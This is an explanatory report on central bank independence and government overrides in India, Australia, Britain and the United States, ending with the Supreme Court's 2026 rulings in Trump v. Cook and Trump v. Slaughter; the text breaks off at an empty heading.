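On 26 October a deputy governor, Viral Acharya, warned in a speech that governments that do not respect central bank independence will sooner or later face the anger of financial markets. Within days, Indian newspapers reported that the finance ministry had written to the governor, Urjit Patel, to seek consultations under section 7, which they said no government had done before. The ministry responded with a statement that called the bank's autonomy "an essential and accepted governance requirement" and did not mention section 7.

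The government could also put its case through the bank's central board, on which its own officials sat. At a long meeting on 19 November, the bank made some concessions. It set up a committee on how much capital it needed, gave commercial banks an extra year to build up part of their capital, and agreed to consider relief for small firms that had fallen behind on their loans. On 10 December Patel resigned, citing personal reasons. The government replaced him the next day with Shaktikanta Das, a former senior finance ministry official.

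Policy moved further toward the government's demands under Das. In January 2019 the bank freed three state-owned banks from the lending restrictions. In February its monetary policy committee cut the policy rate from 6.5% to 6.25%, and in August the bank agreed to transfer a record 1.76 trillion rupees to the government. The rate cut is weak evidence of political influence, because inflation was about 2%, well below the 4% target, which gave the committee good reason to cut anyway. The easing of lending restrictions and the transfer of reserves match the government's demands more closely.

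The government got much of this without issuing a direction. It is hard to say how much the threat contributed, because the government was also pressing through the board and then chose the new governor. Patel's stated reasons for resigning do not settle the question, and few observers took them at face value. The new governor probably influenced the later decisions more than section 7 did. Patel lost the most in the dispute, and the government mainly faced criticism.

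### The Australian argument over keeping the power

Australia is the only one of these countries whose government formally set out to abolish its override and then changed its mind. In April 2023 a three-member panel published the first broad independent review of the Reserve Bank of Australia in decades. One member, Carolyn Wilkins, had been the second most senior official at the Bank of Canada, which is subject to a very similar power. The panel recommended repealing the override, section 11, to protect the bank's independence. No Treasurer had ever used the power, so the government would be giving up little. The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, agreed and introduced a bill to repeal it in November 2023.

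Former Treasurers from both main parties, including Labor's Paul Keating and the Liberal Peter Costello, objected, as did former governors of the bank. They thought the government should have the last word because voters hold it responsible for the economy. Some also feared an emergency in which the board and the government could not agree. The former governors' objections carry particular weight because they were the people a Treasurer could have overruled, and they evidently had not found the power intolerable.

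Without section 11, an Australian government could still overrule the bank by getting Parliament to pass a law. But legislation can take months, and the government usually lacks a majority in the Senate, so repealing the section would have given the Senate an effective veto over any override.

The power soon attracted the kind of demand the review had worried about. The bank had raised its rate from 0.1% in May 2022 to 4.35% in November 2023. In early September 2024 Chalmers said the increases were "smashing the economy". He needed the Greens' votes for the bill after the opposition withdrew its support, and later that month the Greens said they would back it only if he used section 11 to cut rates.

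Chalmers refused. He would have had to declare a formal disagreement with the board and accept responsibility for the lower rate while underlying inflation was still above the bank's 2–3% target range. The board left the rate unchanged that week. In late November the Greens voted for the reform anyway, after the government agreed to keep section 11. The board made the first cut, to 4.1%, in February 2025.

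Both sides can find support in this. The power gave a small party something specific to demand, and the demand might have been harder to refuse with a weaker Treasurer or a closer election. But it had no visible effect on the interest rate, and only Chalmers gave anything up, because he had to abandon part of his reform.

### Britain since 1998

Gordon Brown, the Chancellor who made the Bank of England independent, expected governments to use the reserve power "rarely, if at all". During the debates on the bill, MPs pressed a Treasury minister to say which events of the previous 25 years would have counted as extreme economic circumstances. Salib and Ghazaleh report that she thought sterling's forced exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992 would not have qualified, but the effect of the Gulf War on oil supplies might have. By that standard, very few events since 1998 come close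 to qualifying.

The financial crisis of 2008 surely met the conditions for using section 19, but the Treasury had no reason to use it because the Bank of England was already cutting its rate sharply. The rate fell from 5% in early October 2008 to 0.5% in March 2009, and few Chancellors would have dared to ask for a larger cut. Salib and Ghazaleh found no evidence that anyone contemplated using the power. But the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, did ask officials whether he could use the older 1946 power to direct the Bank to lend more freely to the markets.

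Darling got much of what he wanted by other means. In April 2008, at his urging, the Bank opened a scheme that let commercial banks swap hard-to-sell assets for Treasury bills, which they could sell easily. Allen reports that it lent £185 billion of bills at its peak, with the Treasury covering any losses. The Treasury gave a similar guarantee when the Bank began buying bonds in 2009, and had to approve the operations. The guarantee gave the Treasury a say in the largest monetary operation in the Bank's history without issuing a direction or needing a vote in Parliament.

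Accounts conflict over whether officials discussed using the override in 2020. Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's former chief adviser, told MPs in May 2021 that senior officials had discussed what to do if investors refused to lend to the government during the first Covid lockdown, including finding "emergency powers to tell the Bank of England to buy the debt". The Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, replied in writing that neither he nor Treasury officials had attended meetings on using the power of direction. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had already told a House of Lords committee that nobody had discussed the override in his hearing, and that using it would be "a catastrophic mistake".

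These accounts could all be true if the conversations Cummings remembered were about a contingency and never reached the Bank. In any case, the contingency did not arise. In March 2020 the Bank cut its rate to 0.1% and announced £200 billion of further bond purchases, which helped hold down the government's borrowing costs. The Bank said it was acting only to meet its inflation target. Some investors suspected it was also trying to help the government borrow, and the public record cannot rule that out, because the same purchases would have served both aims.

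In 2022, by contrast, the government itself set off the crisis. In September Liz Truss's new government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and the price of government bonds collapsed. The Bank decided on its own initiative to protect pension funds, and bought £19.3 billion of bonds over about two and a half weeks. A direction would have been of little use to ministers. They would have had to declare an economic emergency that they had caused and suspend the Bank's inflation objective while inflation was close to 10%, which was unlikely to reassure investors. An order for easier money would also have contradicted Truss's suggestions over the summer that the Bank was too soft on inflation. The government bore the consequences of the crisis. Truss dismissed her Chancellor on the last day of the Bank's purchases and announced her own resignation six days later.

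In none of these three crises did the Treasury visibly want a policy that the Bank was refusing to carry out, so the situation section 19 was written for has never arisen. It could arise now that the Bank is raising rates again, but the Bank's recent critics have mostly not called for the power to be used. In June 2025 Richard Tice, the deputy leader of the right-wing party Reform UK, wrote to Bailey to demand that the Bank stop selling the bonds it had bought, but he did not call for a Treasury direction. The parliamentary inquiry that began in 2026 is examining the whole framework of independence, so it could recommend changes to the reserve power before anyone has used it.

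## How have American presidents pressed the Federal Reserve without dismissing anyone?

American presidents cannot override the Federal Reserve (the Fed), so they have pressed it with telephone calls, public complaints, newspaper leaks and the choice of the next chair. Richard Nixon used all of these on Arthur Burns, then the Fed's chair, before the 1972 election. Two earlier presidents had tried to press the Fed and mostly failed.

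### Truman and Johnson

During the Second World War the Fed held down interest rates on government bonds so that the Treasury could borrow cheaply. It had to create money to buy any bonds that investors would not hold at those rates. It was still doing so when the Korean War pushed up inflation in 1950, and its officials wanted to stop. In December Harry Truman asked the Board for a public commitment to the fixed rates, according to FRASER's *Treasury-Federal Reserve Accord of 1951*, a timeline in the Fed's digital archive.

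At the end of January 1951 Truman summoned the whole Federal Open Market Committee, which sets monetary policy and includes Board members and heads of the regional reserve banks. The committee promised nothing, but the White House announced that it had agreed. Marriner Eccles, whom Truman had declined to reappoint as chair in 1948 but who was still on the Board, gave two newspapers a memorandum contradicting the announcement, as Federal Reserve History's *From WWII to the Treasury-Fed Accord* recounts. The historian Robert Hetzel says in Marketplace's *How a divorce between the Treasury and Fed helped build the modern economy* (2022) that the Treasury then knew Congress would not back it. On 4 March the two sides announced the Accord, which gradually freed the Fed from supporting bond prices. Brookings' *What is the Treasury-Fed Accord of 1951 and why is it important* dates the full break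 to 1953.

Truman's White House forced the Fed's chair, Thomas McCabe, to resign, which comes close to a dismissal, and replaced him with William McChesney Martin, a Treasury official. But Federal Reserve History notes that Martin was not under the Treasury's control.

Lyndon Johnson wanted cheap credit while he paid for the Vietnam War and new social programmes. In late 1965 he kept asking Fed chairman William McChesney Martin to wait for the January budget before raising rates. Martin had learned from a senator that war spending was about 25% above the official figures, as Fessenden recounts in *1965* (2016). On 3 December the Board voted four to three to raise the discount rate, which the Fed charges banks for loans, from 4% to 4.5%.

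Johnson publicly expressed "regret", as Time's *The Administration* reported. He privately told his Treasury secretary to find a replacement for Martin, but learned that a president cannot fire a Fed chair over a disagreement, according to Marketplace's *A president and his Fed chair clash* (2020). He then called Martin to his Texas ranch and berated him. Martin answered that the law gave the Board the final decision, and the rate increase remained in place.

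Johnson had more success with a bargain. In spring 1967 the Board cut the discount rate back to 4% on condition that Johnson push a tax rise through Congress. The tax rise did not pass until 1968. Martin later told Congress that the Fed's willingness to restrain inflation had lost credibility. Inflation averaged 1.5% a year from 1952 to 1965 and about 4.5% in the years after. Burns inherited this problem in 1970.

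### Nixon and Burns

Nixon blamed a weak economy for his narrow defeat in the 1960 election. In March of that year, Burns, an authority on business cycles, had warned him of the slowdown and urged looser credit, but Eisenhower's cabinet would not act. According to his aide John Ehrlichman, Nixon told Burns in October 1969 that he was counting on him to prevent a recession. He also joked about "the myth of the autonomous Fed" and suggested that Burns send messages through Ehrlichman to keep up appearances.

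Nixon wanted faster growth in the money supply. Most economists then tracked it using M1, which is roughly cash plus money in current accounts. By mid-1971 the White House was trying to frighten Burns through the press. It planted a false story that he wanted a large pay rise, when he had suggested a pay cut. It also leaked proposals to enlarge the Board, so that Nixon could appoint a majority, and to give the White House more control over it. Burns had written in his diary in March that "the President will do anything to be reelected".

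*How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (Abrams 2006) transcribes the relevant White House tapes from October 1971 onward. On 10 October Nixon told Burns that he feared losing office, and he dismissed worries about excess liquidity as "just bullshit". Burns resisted, saying that the banks already had plenty of liquidity and predicting a recovery.

Two months later Burns himself wanted to ease faster. He called Nixon on 10 December to say that the Board had cut the discount rate again, to 4.5%. He meant the cut to put the Open Market Committee "on notice" that he wanted more aggressive steps. "Time is getting short," he said. Nixon advised him to "kick 'em in the rump a little". Four days later the committee voted unanimously to ease, but one member voted "reluctantly" and another had "serious doubts". By then, only four of the twelve regional reserve banks had adopted the latest discount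 rate cut.

Nixon still did not trust Burns. On Christmas Eve, Nixon's budget director, George Shultz, said it had been good to discuss Board appointments with Burns so that Burns would see he did not have complete control. Nixon never nominated Burns's preferred candidate. On 14 February 1972, Nixon told Shultz that "war is going to be declared if he doesn't come around some". Minutes later, Nixon told Burns that he did not care what the Fed did in April, presumably because a change that late would not affect the economy until after the November election.

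The Fed had already eased sharply. The federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight, had fallen from 4.59% to 3.43% since 10 December, and M1 had grown at an annual rate of 10%. Abrams's figures show the change over the whole period. M2 is a broader measure of money than M1 and includes savings deposits.

| Year | Federal funds rate on 1 January | M1 growth | M2 growth | Consumer price inflation |
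|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 8.71% | 4.5% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| 1971 | 4.82% | 6.8% | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| 1972 | 4.05% | 7.6% (first half, annualised) | 11.7% (first half, annualised) | 3.6% |

Unemployment fell from 6.0% in July 1971 to 5.3% by the election, which Nixon won by a landslide. Inflation then rose to 9.6% in 1973 and 11.8% in 1974. The Fed had begun to raise rates before the election. By November 1973, the federal funds rate was 9.71% and a recession was starting. *The Political Business Cycle*, a later paper on the tapes, concludes that Nixon understood the risks and accepted long-term damage to the economy for his own short-term benefit.

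### Did the pressure cause the inflation?

Burns might have eased monetary policy without any pressure. By 1971 he doubted that tight money could control inflation, because the recession of 1970 had done little to slow it. He told Congress that summer that the rules of economics were "not working in quite the way they used to". He had called for wage and price controls since May 1970, against Nixon's wishes, and Nixon imposed them in August 1971. With the controls in place, Burns could reasonably have believed that easier money would create jobs without adding much to inflation. He also had a technical reason to ease, since M1 growth had slowed to an annual rate of 4.6% in the second half of the year.

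Burns's beliefs do not explain the timing very well. He already held them in October, when the controls were in force, yet he saw little need to ease. By December unemployment had risen only 0.2 percentage points. He also favored looser policy than many of his colleagues, who had the same economic data. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, counts 22 dissenting votes on the committee between Burns's arrival and Nixon's re-election, 20 of them for tighter policy. Of the 17 dissents between the election and Nixon's resignation, 12 were for easier policy.

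Poor data probably mattered too. Johnson's advisers had aimed for unemployment of about 4%, and many economists still thought this achievable in 1971. Economists later estimated that the natural rate in 1971 was nearer 6%, about where unemployment already was. Holding unemployment that far below its natural rate takes ever higher inflation, because people come to expect each increase. The economist Athanasios Orphanides argued in the early 2000s that misjudgements of how low unemployment could go explain much of the inflation of the 1970s.

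But this mistake was widespread and lasted for years, so it can't easily explain a sudden easing in one winter. The economists Christina and David Romer estimated how the Fed normally responded to its own forecasts, including the inaccurate ones, and treated the rest of each rate change as unexplained. Drechsel points out that on their measure the Fed eased by more than 1.5 percentage points in the last quarter of 1971 without an economic reason. Some of that could still reflect Burns's faith in price controls.

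The controls also distort the inflation figures. They held prices down in 1972, and the government removed them in stages during 1973, so some of the 1973 jump was inflation delayed from 1972. In the University of Delaware's *Nixon tapes research unearths economic surprises*, Abrams says the controls "failed miserably", as Nixon had predicted. Oil explains much of the inflation of 1974 but not how the rise in inflation began, because inflation had already passed 7% when Arab producers started their embargo in October 1973. Prices had also risen by 6.2% in 1969, before Burns took office.

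Abrams thinks Burns's motives may never be settled. Most likely, Burns was already inclined to ease monetary policy, Nixon's pressure led him to ease it sooner and further, and this added to inflation that had several other causes.

### Measuring pressure from the presidents' diaries

Drechsel tried to estimate how much political pressure adds to inflation. He used the official minute-by-minute diaries of presidents' meetings and calls from 1933 to 2016, and found more than 800 contacts with Fed officials. Nixon had 160 of them and Bill Clinton only six. The average was three per quarter, but Nixon and Burns met 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971.

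A president may also call the Fed chair for advice, especially in a recession, so the number of contacts is a poor measure of pressure. Drechsel isolates the pressure in three steps:

1. He fits a statistical model, called a vector autoregression, to quarterly figures for contacts, a short-term interest rate, prices, output, government spending and the budget deficit. The model predicts each figure from the previous eight quarters of all six. The prediction errors are that quarter's surprises.
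2. The surprises have several underlying causes, and there are many ways to divide them up. Drechsel keeps only the divisions in which one cause, a "political pressure shock", raises contacts, lowers the interest rate and raises prices when it first hits.
3. He then requires this shock to explain more of the jump in contacts in late 1971 than all the other causes combined. This is where he brings in the history of Nixon and Burns.

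In his model, ten extra contacts in a quarter lower the interest rate by about one percentage point and leave prices about 4% higher after several years. Seventeen contacts over six months, half of Nixon's total in late 1971, would raise prices by about 7%. By the same arithmetic, all 34 would raise them by about 14%. US prices doubled between 1971 and 1981, so even that would be less than a fifth of the rise.

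Drechsel finds no clear gain in output or employment from the pressure. In the same model, an ordinary interest rate cut raises output by about 2% after two years and has only a brief effect on prices. He thinks the difference arises because people notice the pressure and expect more inflation. Five to six years after a pressure shock, professional forecasters' expected inflation is about four percentage points higher, versus about one point after an ordinary easing of the same size. When he looks only at pressure that led to newspaper coverage, the effect on prices doubles to more than 8%. These results fit Barro and Gordon's model, in which expected inflation creates no jobs.

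This method can't show whether Burns gave in to Nixon, because it assumes that he did. It also depends heavily on that one episode. Without the third step, the estimated effect on prices is close to zero after three quarters. The price effect is weaker when Drechsel leaves out the years before the 1951 Accord. The estimates are imprecise, and he relies mainly on ranges with a 68% probability of containing the true value. The range for output includes both a substantial gain and a substantial loss. The diaries miss any pressure that did not involve the president in person, such as Shultz's talks with Burns and the salary story.

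Handlan (2024), in *Discussion*, a commentary on an earlier version of Drechsel's paper, raised the problem that many other shocks also pushed up inflation in the 1970s. Drechsel's checks partly answer this. His results change little when he adds oil prices to the model, or when he adds Johnson's clashes with Martin as a second source of evidence. He also looked for a general inflation shock in late 1971, without using the contacts, to pick up events such as the end of the dollar's link to gold that August. That shock raised inflation only briefly. The direction of his result therefore seems more secure than its size.

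### Carter, Reagan and Bush

In Drechsel's model, political pressure also accounts for some of the inflation under Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter. Carter may not have had to ask for loose policy. Burns's term as chair was due to end in early 1978, and Drechsel cites an argument that he kept policy unusually loose in Carter's first year because he hoped for another term. But Carter replaced him in March 1978 with G. William Miller, a businessman who was slow to raise rates. Consumer prices rose by more than 13% during 1979, and that spring Carter's own advisers were pressing Miller for tighter money. In August Carter moved Miller to the Treasury and appointed Paul Volcker to chair the Fed, having now changed the chair twice in eighteen months without dismissing anyone.

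As Fed chairman, Paul Volcker brought inflation down with very high interest rates and a deep recession. In his memoir, *Keeping At It* (2018), he describes a White House meeting with Ronald Reagan in the summer of 1984. Reagan's chief of staff, James Baker, told Volcker that the president was ordering him not to raise rates before the election. Reagan said nothing, and Volcker walked out without replying. Baker made no threat, and Volcker had not been planning to raise rates anyway. The federal funds rate fell by about three percentage points between August and December as the economy slowed. An outsider who knew of the order but not of Volcker's plans would probably have concluded that he had obeyed it.

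Public pressure can also backfire by giving the Fed a reason to delay a rate cut. In June 1992, with unemployment rising before an election, George H. W. Bush called openly for lower rates. *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (Bianchi, Kind and Kung, 2019) quotes a Fed governor who told the next committee meeting, "We'd clearly establish credibility if we stood tall." Another governor worried that a cut would look political. The committee left the rate alone. The next day's figures showed higher unemployment, and the chair, Alan Greenspan, cut the rate by half a percentage point.

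### Trump and Powell

Clinton's administration, as a rule, did not comment on the Fed, and later presidents mostly did the same until Donald Trump. On 16 April 2018 Trump complained on Twitter that the United States kept raising interest rates, which he called "not acceptable". He later asked the Fed to cut rates by a full percentage point, then to lower them to zero or below, and to stop reducing its bond holdings. In August 2019 he asked whether the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, or China's leader was the bigger enemy. The Fed kept raising its rate until December 2018, held it at 2.25–2.5%, and then cut it three times between July and October 2019.

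Bianchi and colleagues measured the effect of the tweets using federal funds futures, contracts whose prices reflect the interest rate traders expect in a given month. They selected 49 tweets that criticised the Fed and called for lower rates, leaving out those with other economic news. For each tweet, they compared the last trade before it with the first trade at least five minutes after it. Other important news is unlikely to arrive in so short a time, so prices should not have moved if traders had thought the Fed immune to pressure.

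The average tweet lowered the expected rate by 0.0026 percentage points, equivalent to a one-percentage-point increase in the probability of a quarter-point cut. For contracts that covered eleven or twelve future Fed meetings, the fall was 0.0064 points. Traders apparently thought the Fed might give way eventually, if not at its next meeting. Contracts that expired before the next meeting did not move, nor did prices after randomly chosen Trump tweets on other subjects. Together, the 49 tweets lowered the expected rate by between 0.10 and 0.27 points, depending on the contract. Measured over a full day, the total is between 0.64 and 1.15 points, but that includes reactions to other news, and there was a lot of news about the trade war with China in the summer of 2019.

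This is good evidence that traders doubted the Fed's independence, but it doesn't show that the Fed yielded. To test that, Bianchi and colleagues put the market reactions into a monthly model similar to Drechsel's, covering October 2001 to February 2020. They estimate that by the end of that period the tweets had lowered the policy rate by about 0.7 percentage points and raised output by 1.5%, and that the boost to share prices peaked at close to 18%. These effects look too large for such small market reactions, and the margins of error are wide. The estimated gain in output is also hard to reconcile with Drechsel's finding of no clear gain.

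The timing of Trump's tweets also makes it harder to argue that they changed Fed policy. Only five of the 49 came before the end of January 2019, when the Fed signalled that it would stop raising rates, although Trump had also complained in interviews. Thirty-one came after the first rate cut. The Fed had other reasons to cut, including weak growth abroad, inflation below its 2% target and uncertainty over trade, partly caused by Trump's tariffs.

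The tweets may still have had an indirect effect. Fed officials pay attention to what markets expect, because leaving the rate unchanged when traders expect a cut tightens financial conditions. The market's expectation of a cut was one of the reported reasons for the July 2019 rate cut. If the tweets strengthened that expectation, they could have influenced even officials who ignored Trump. He got at most a small part of what he asked for, since the Fed's rate was still at least 1.5% at the end of 2019.

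Markets reacted more strongly to the possibility that Trump would remove Powell than to his tweets. When news broke on 18 June 2019 that Trump had asked White House lawyers whether he could do so, the interest rate that traders expected at long horizons fell by about 0.04 percentage points. That was roughly six times the effect of an average tweet on the longest contracts.

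## Can a president dismiss a Federal Reserve governor?

A president may dismiss a Federal Reserve governor only "for cause", and no president has yet succeeded. Donald Trump was the first to try. He sent Governor Lisa Cook a dismissal letter in August 2025, but the courts kept her in office. In early December 2026 a White House committee was preparing to hear the accusation against her. In the meantime the Justice Department had pursued and dropped a criminal investigation of the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell.

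### What the law protects

The Fed's Board has seven governors, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Under section 242 of title 12 of the United States Code, each serves a fourteen-year term "unless sooner removed for cause by the President". One term ends every two years, so a president who waits for terms to expire can fill two seats in four years and needs about eight years to appoint a majority, although governors often leave early. The governors set interest rates together with five of the twelve regional bank presidents. Dismissing one governor changes one of the twelve votes on interest rates and one of the seven on the Board, which regulates banks and approves the appointment of the regional presidents.

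The chair's post has less certain protection. Under Section 242, the president chooses a chair from among the governors for four years, with the Senate's consent, but the section does not repeat the words "for cause" for the chair. On one reading, the president can demote a chair to ordinary governor at any time. One objection is that a four-year term and a Senate vote would be odd if the president could end the appointment at will. A footnote in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court's ruling on Cook's dismissal, weakens that objection by treating a term as a maximum where the statute does not protect the officer from removal. Nobody has tested how this applies to the chair. A demoted chair would still have a vote, and the rate-setting committee elects its own chair, so it could keep the same person in charge of monetary policy.

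Until 2026 the main precedent for protecting Fed governors from dismissal was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. In *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court had ruled that a president could remove a postmaster without the Senate's consent, in language broad enough to cover almost any official. Franklin Roosevelt then dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the FTC. The law allowed this only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Roosevelt alleged none of them. Humphrey died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court sided with the executor, reasoning that the FTC's work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's, so Congress could limit the president's power to remove its members. In 1933 Congress had accidentally deleted the clause that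 allowed members of the Fed's board to be removed only for cause, and it restored the clause three months after the decision.

Later justices doubted that reasoning, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) recounts. By 2025 the Court had spent fifteen years narrowing the decision without overruling it, and Trump had begun dismissing dozens of members of protected agencies.

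### The letter to Lisa Cook

Joe Biden appointed Cook in 2022 to finish another governor's term, and reappointed her in 2023 to a full term that runs to 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, who heads the federal agency that regulates the largest buyers of American mortgages, posted a letter on social media accusing her of mortgage fraud. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" Two days later he told reporters he would fire her if she didn't resign, and on 25 August he sent the dismissal letter.

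The accusation concerns two loans that Cook took out in 2021, before she joined the Fed. On 18 June she signed a $203,000 mortgage on a property in Michigan, and two weeks later she signed one for $540,000 on a property in Georgia. According to the accusation, she stated each time that the property would be her main home for the next year. Lenders often charge less for a main home, and knowingly making a false statement to get a cheaper loan is a federal crime. Trump wrote that she could not have intended to keep both promises, and that the episode showed at least "gross negligence".

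Cook denies committing fraud. In September 2025 Reuters reported that an earlier loan estimate had described the Georgia property as a vacation home. The estimate is some evidence that she was not trying to deceive the lender, though it doesn't explain the later agreement. Christopher Rugaber of the Associated Press reported in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026) that no prosecutor had charged her by mid-October 2026.

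The timing made many people suspect another motive. Trump had been demanding much lower interest rates for months. The day after the letter, he told his cabinet that he would soon have a majority on the Board. He had appointed two governors in his first term and was filling a third seat, so filling Cook's seat would have given him four appointees out of seven.

Cook sued on 28 August. On 9 September a federal district judge, Jia Cobb, issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that let Cook keep working during the case. Cobb reasoned that "cause" covered only what a governor did in office, and that Trump had violated Cook's constitutional right to due process by giving her no proper chance to answer. The day before a Fed meeting began, an appeals court voted two to one against suspending the order. The government went to the Supreme Court, which left Cook in place for nine months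 while it considered the matter.

### What the majority decided

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cook by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion, joined by Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. The Court only had to decide whether to suspend the injunction, but Roberts also answered several larger questions, because he thought the government's arguments would leave governors with hardly more protection than officials the president can dismiss at will.

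The government argued first that only the president could judge whether there was cause, so no court could review the decision. Roberts agreed that only the president can decide to remove a governor, short of impeachment by Congress. But courts must still interpret the law that limits the decision. The government had conceded that a court could intervene if a president named no cause, and a court can't tell whether a president has named one without deciding what "cause" means.

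The government argued that cause meant any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, except a policy disagreement. Cook argued that it meant only poor performance in office or ineligibility for the post. Roberts rejected the government's definition as too lenient and Cook's as too strict. He set "a substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The central question is whether the cause shows unfitness for the post or the president just wants someone more agreeable. Courts should give the president's judgement some deference, but they need not be naive about motives.

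Under this test, deliberate fraud would probably justify dismissal. A governor helps regulate banks, so lying to a bank for a cheaper loan bears on the job even if it happened years earlier. A careless mistake on a form probably would not. The hardest case for a court would be the one in Trump's letter, gross negligence without proof of intent.

The government's third argument was that a court could not keep Cook in office during the lawsuit, only award her back pay if she won. Roberts pointed out that a president could then remove a governor for no good reason and keep her out until the lawsuit ended. A lawsuit can easily outlast a president's remaining time in office, so this part of the ruling may matter more in practice than the definition of cause.

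Cook won on a different point, because Trump had not given her notice of the charges and a chance to respond. Section 242 mentions neither, but Roberts relied on Supreme Court decisions from 1901 and 1903 that required both for an officer with a fixed term. He argued that Congress knew of that rule when it wrote the Federal Reserve Act in 1913 and so had no need to spell it out. To meet this modest requirement, the president must explain the evidence, give the governor some way to reply and set a deadline. An exchange of documents may be enough, but a social media post demanding that Cook resign was not.

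### What it left open

The Court did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud, or whether her conduct would be sufficient cause to remove her. It had little basis for deciding, because the record did not include the mortgage documents. It also declined to define cause fully or to rule on her constitutional claim to due process. Kavanaugh stressed in a separate opinion that whether Trump can lawfully remove her will depend largely on facts that no court has yet established.

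In a footnote to the ruling, Roberts also read the injunction as blocking only the August 2025 letter. Trump could therefore try again to remove Cook, with proper notice and a hearing, and Cook could then ask the courts to review the result.

Congress could settle some of this itself. It could list the permitted causes for dismissal, specify how a hearing must work, or remove the protection altogether, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

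### The four dissenters

All four dissenters would have suspended the injunction and let Trump remove Cook while her lawsuit went on. Their reasons differed, and only one thought the Constitution entitled the president to dismiss governors at will.

Justice Clarence Thomas rejected nearly every step of the majority's argument. He read "cause" as the weakest protection Congress could give, and thought an apparent lie on a loan application was easily enough to justify dismissal. He wrote that it would be grounds to dismiss a loan officer, let alone someone who regulates the whole banking system. He found no right to a hearing in the statute. Dozens of other laws expressly require one, including a labour relations law that Congress passed a month before it restored the Fed's for-cause clause in 1935. The officers in both old cases that Roberts cited had lost, and Thomas regarded the sentence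 about hearings as a passing remark. His argument about the text is strong. Roberts's best answer is that for-cause protection would do little if a president could announce a cause and immediately act on it.

Thomas considered the protection itself unconstitutional, which the government had not argued. He reasoned that the Board exercises executive power and that the Constitution gives all of that power to the president. He added that the Supreme Court had never before upheld an injunction against a president's removal of an executive officer.

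Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Neil Gorsuch, objected mainly to how much the majority had decided. The lawsuit was 21 days old when it reached the Supreme Court, and the lower courts had addressed only a few of the issues. Alito would have ruled only on Cobb's two grounds for the injunction, and he thought both were wrong. He argued that a governor's earlier conduct could count as cause, and that the constitutional right to due process did not apply because a public office is not its holder's private property. He took no position on the Fed's constitutional status.

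Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with Alito about the scope of the ruling and argued that the majority should not have left Cobb's order in force if it wanted Trump to be able to try again. The order barred Cook's removal on "the grounds" in Trump's letter, which meant the alleged mortgage fraud. On its ordinary wording, it would block her removal for that alleged fraud even after a fair hearing. Roberts replied that neither party read the order so broadly. Barrett's reading fits the wording better, but the difference may have no practical effect because both parties and five justices accepted the narrower reading.

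Jackson, who was in the majority, wrote separately that the government had shown no real harm from keeping Cook in her job. Its only complaint was that the president had to keep an official he wanted to dismiss, and whether he was entitled to dismiss her was still in dispute.

### Why the Fed and not the other agencies?

On the same day, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended the protection from dismissal that FTC members had held since 1935. Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. He claimed no misconduct and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court ruled six to three that he was entitled to dismiss them, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

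Roberts, who wrote this opinion too, argued that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, and that the president can't be responsible for officials he can't remove. An agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules for private parties, judges their cases or sues them for the government. The FTC does all three, as do many other agencies, including those that oversee labour relations, energy and consumer products. Their members have probably lost their protection as well.

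The Fed's Board also does much of what the FTC does. It can fine banks up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules, limit the fees on debit card payments and ban people from working in banking. These look like executive powers under the test in *Slaughter*, which raises the question of why the president cannot dismiss a governor at will.

Roberts based his answer on history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816. Private shareholders chose most of their directors, and the president did not control the banks. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political management would destroy such a bank's credit. Roberts concluded that the founders had accepted independence in this one area and that the Fed continues their tradition.

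The comparison between the Fed and the early banks is weak in places. The early banks influenced the supply of money, but they did not regulate other banks by law or fine anyone. And according to the *Cook* opinion itself, the president appointed five of the Second Bank's 25 directors and could remove those five, but not the directors chosen by shareholders. The president appoints all seven Fed governors, so the closest historical parallel to Lisa Cook is a director whom the president could dismiss.

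Barrett asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception to it. Sotomayor, who dissented in *Slaughter*, criticized the same inconsistency but favored a broader exception. If the founders accepted that some public functions should be free of political interference, she saw no reason to stop at monetary policy. Roberts said the tradition could adapt to a more complex economy. He also warned that the ruling did not let Congress give the Fed new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. The law firm Jones Day (2026) considers it an open question how much executive power the Fed may hold while its governors keep their protection from dismissal.

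The practical reason was probably at least as important as the historical one. Kavanaugh wrote that if the Court had left the question open after *Slaughter*, people would have wondered whether the president could immediately dismiss several governors, and markets might have suffered. The two opinions also weigh the same trade-off differently. In *Slaughter*, Roberts wrote that voters need to know whom to blame, which requires a president in full control. In *Cook*, he described how the Continental Congress had to "tie its own hands" because nobody trusted the money it printed. Kydland and Prescott later formalized this argument for delegation. It justifies an exception for money as a matter of policy, but it also applies to some other agencies, where Congress cannot act on it under *Slaughter*.

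Only Roberts and Kavanaugh joined both majorities. The other three justices who voted for Cook would have kept the protection for the FTC as well. The exception therefore looks fragile, although only Thomas has said it is wrong. Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett said the Court should not have decided the question yet.

### The committee of inquiry

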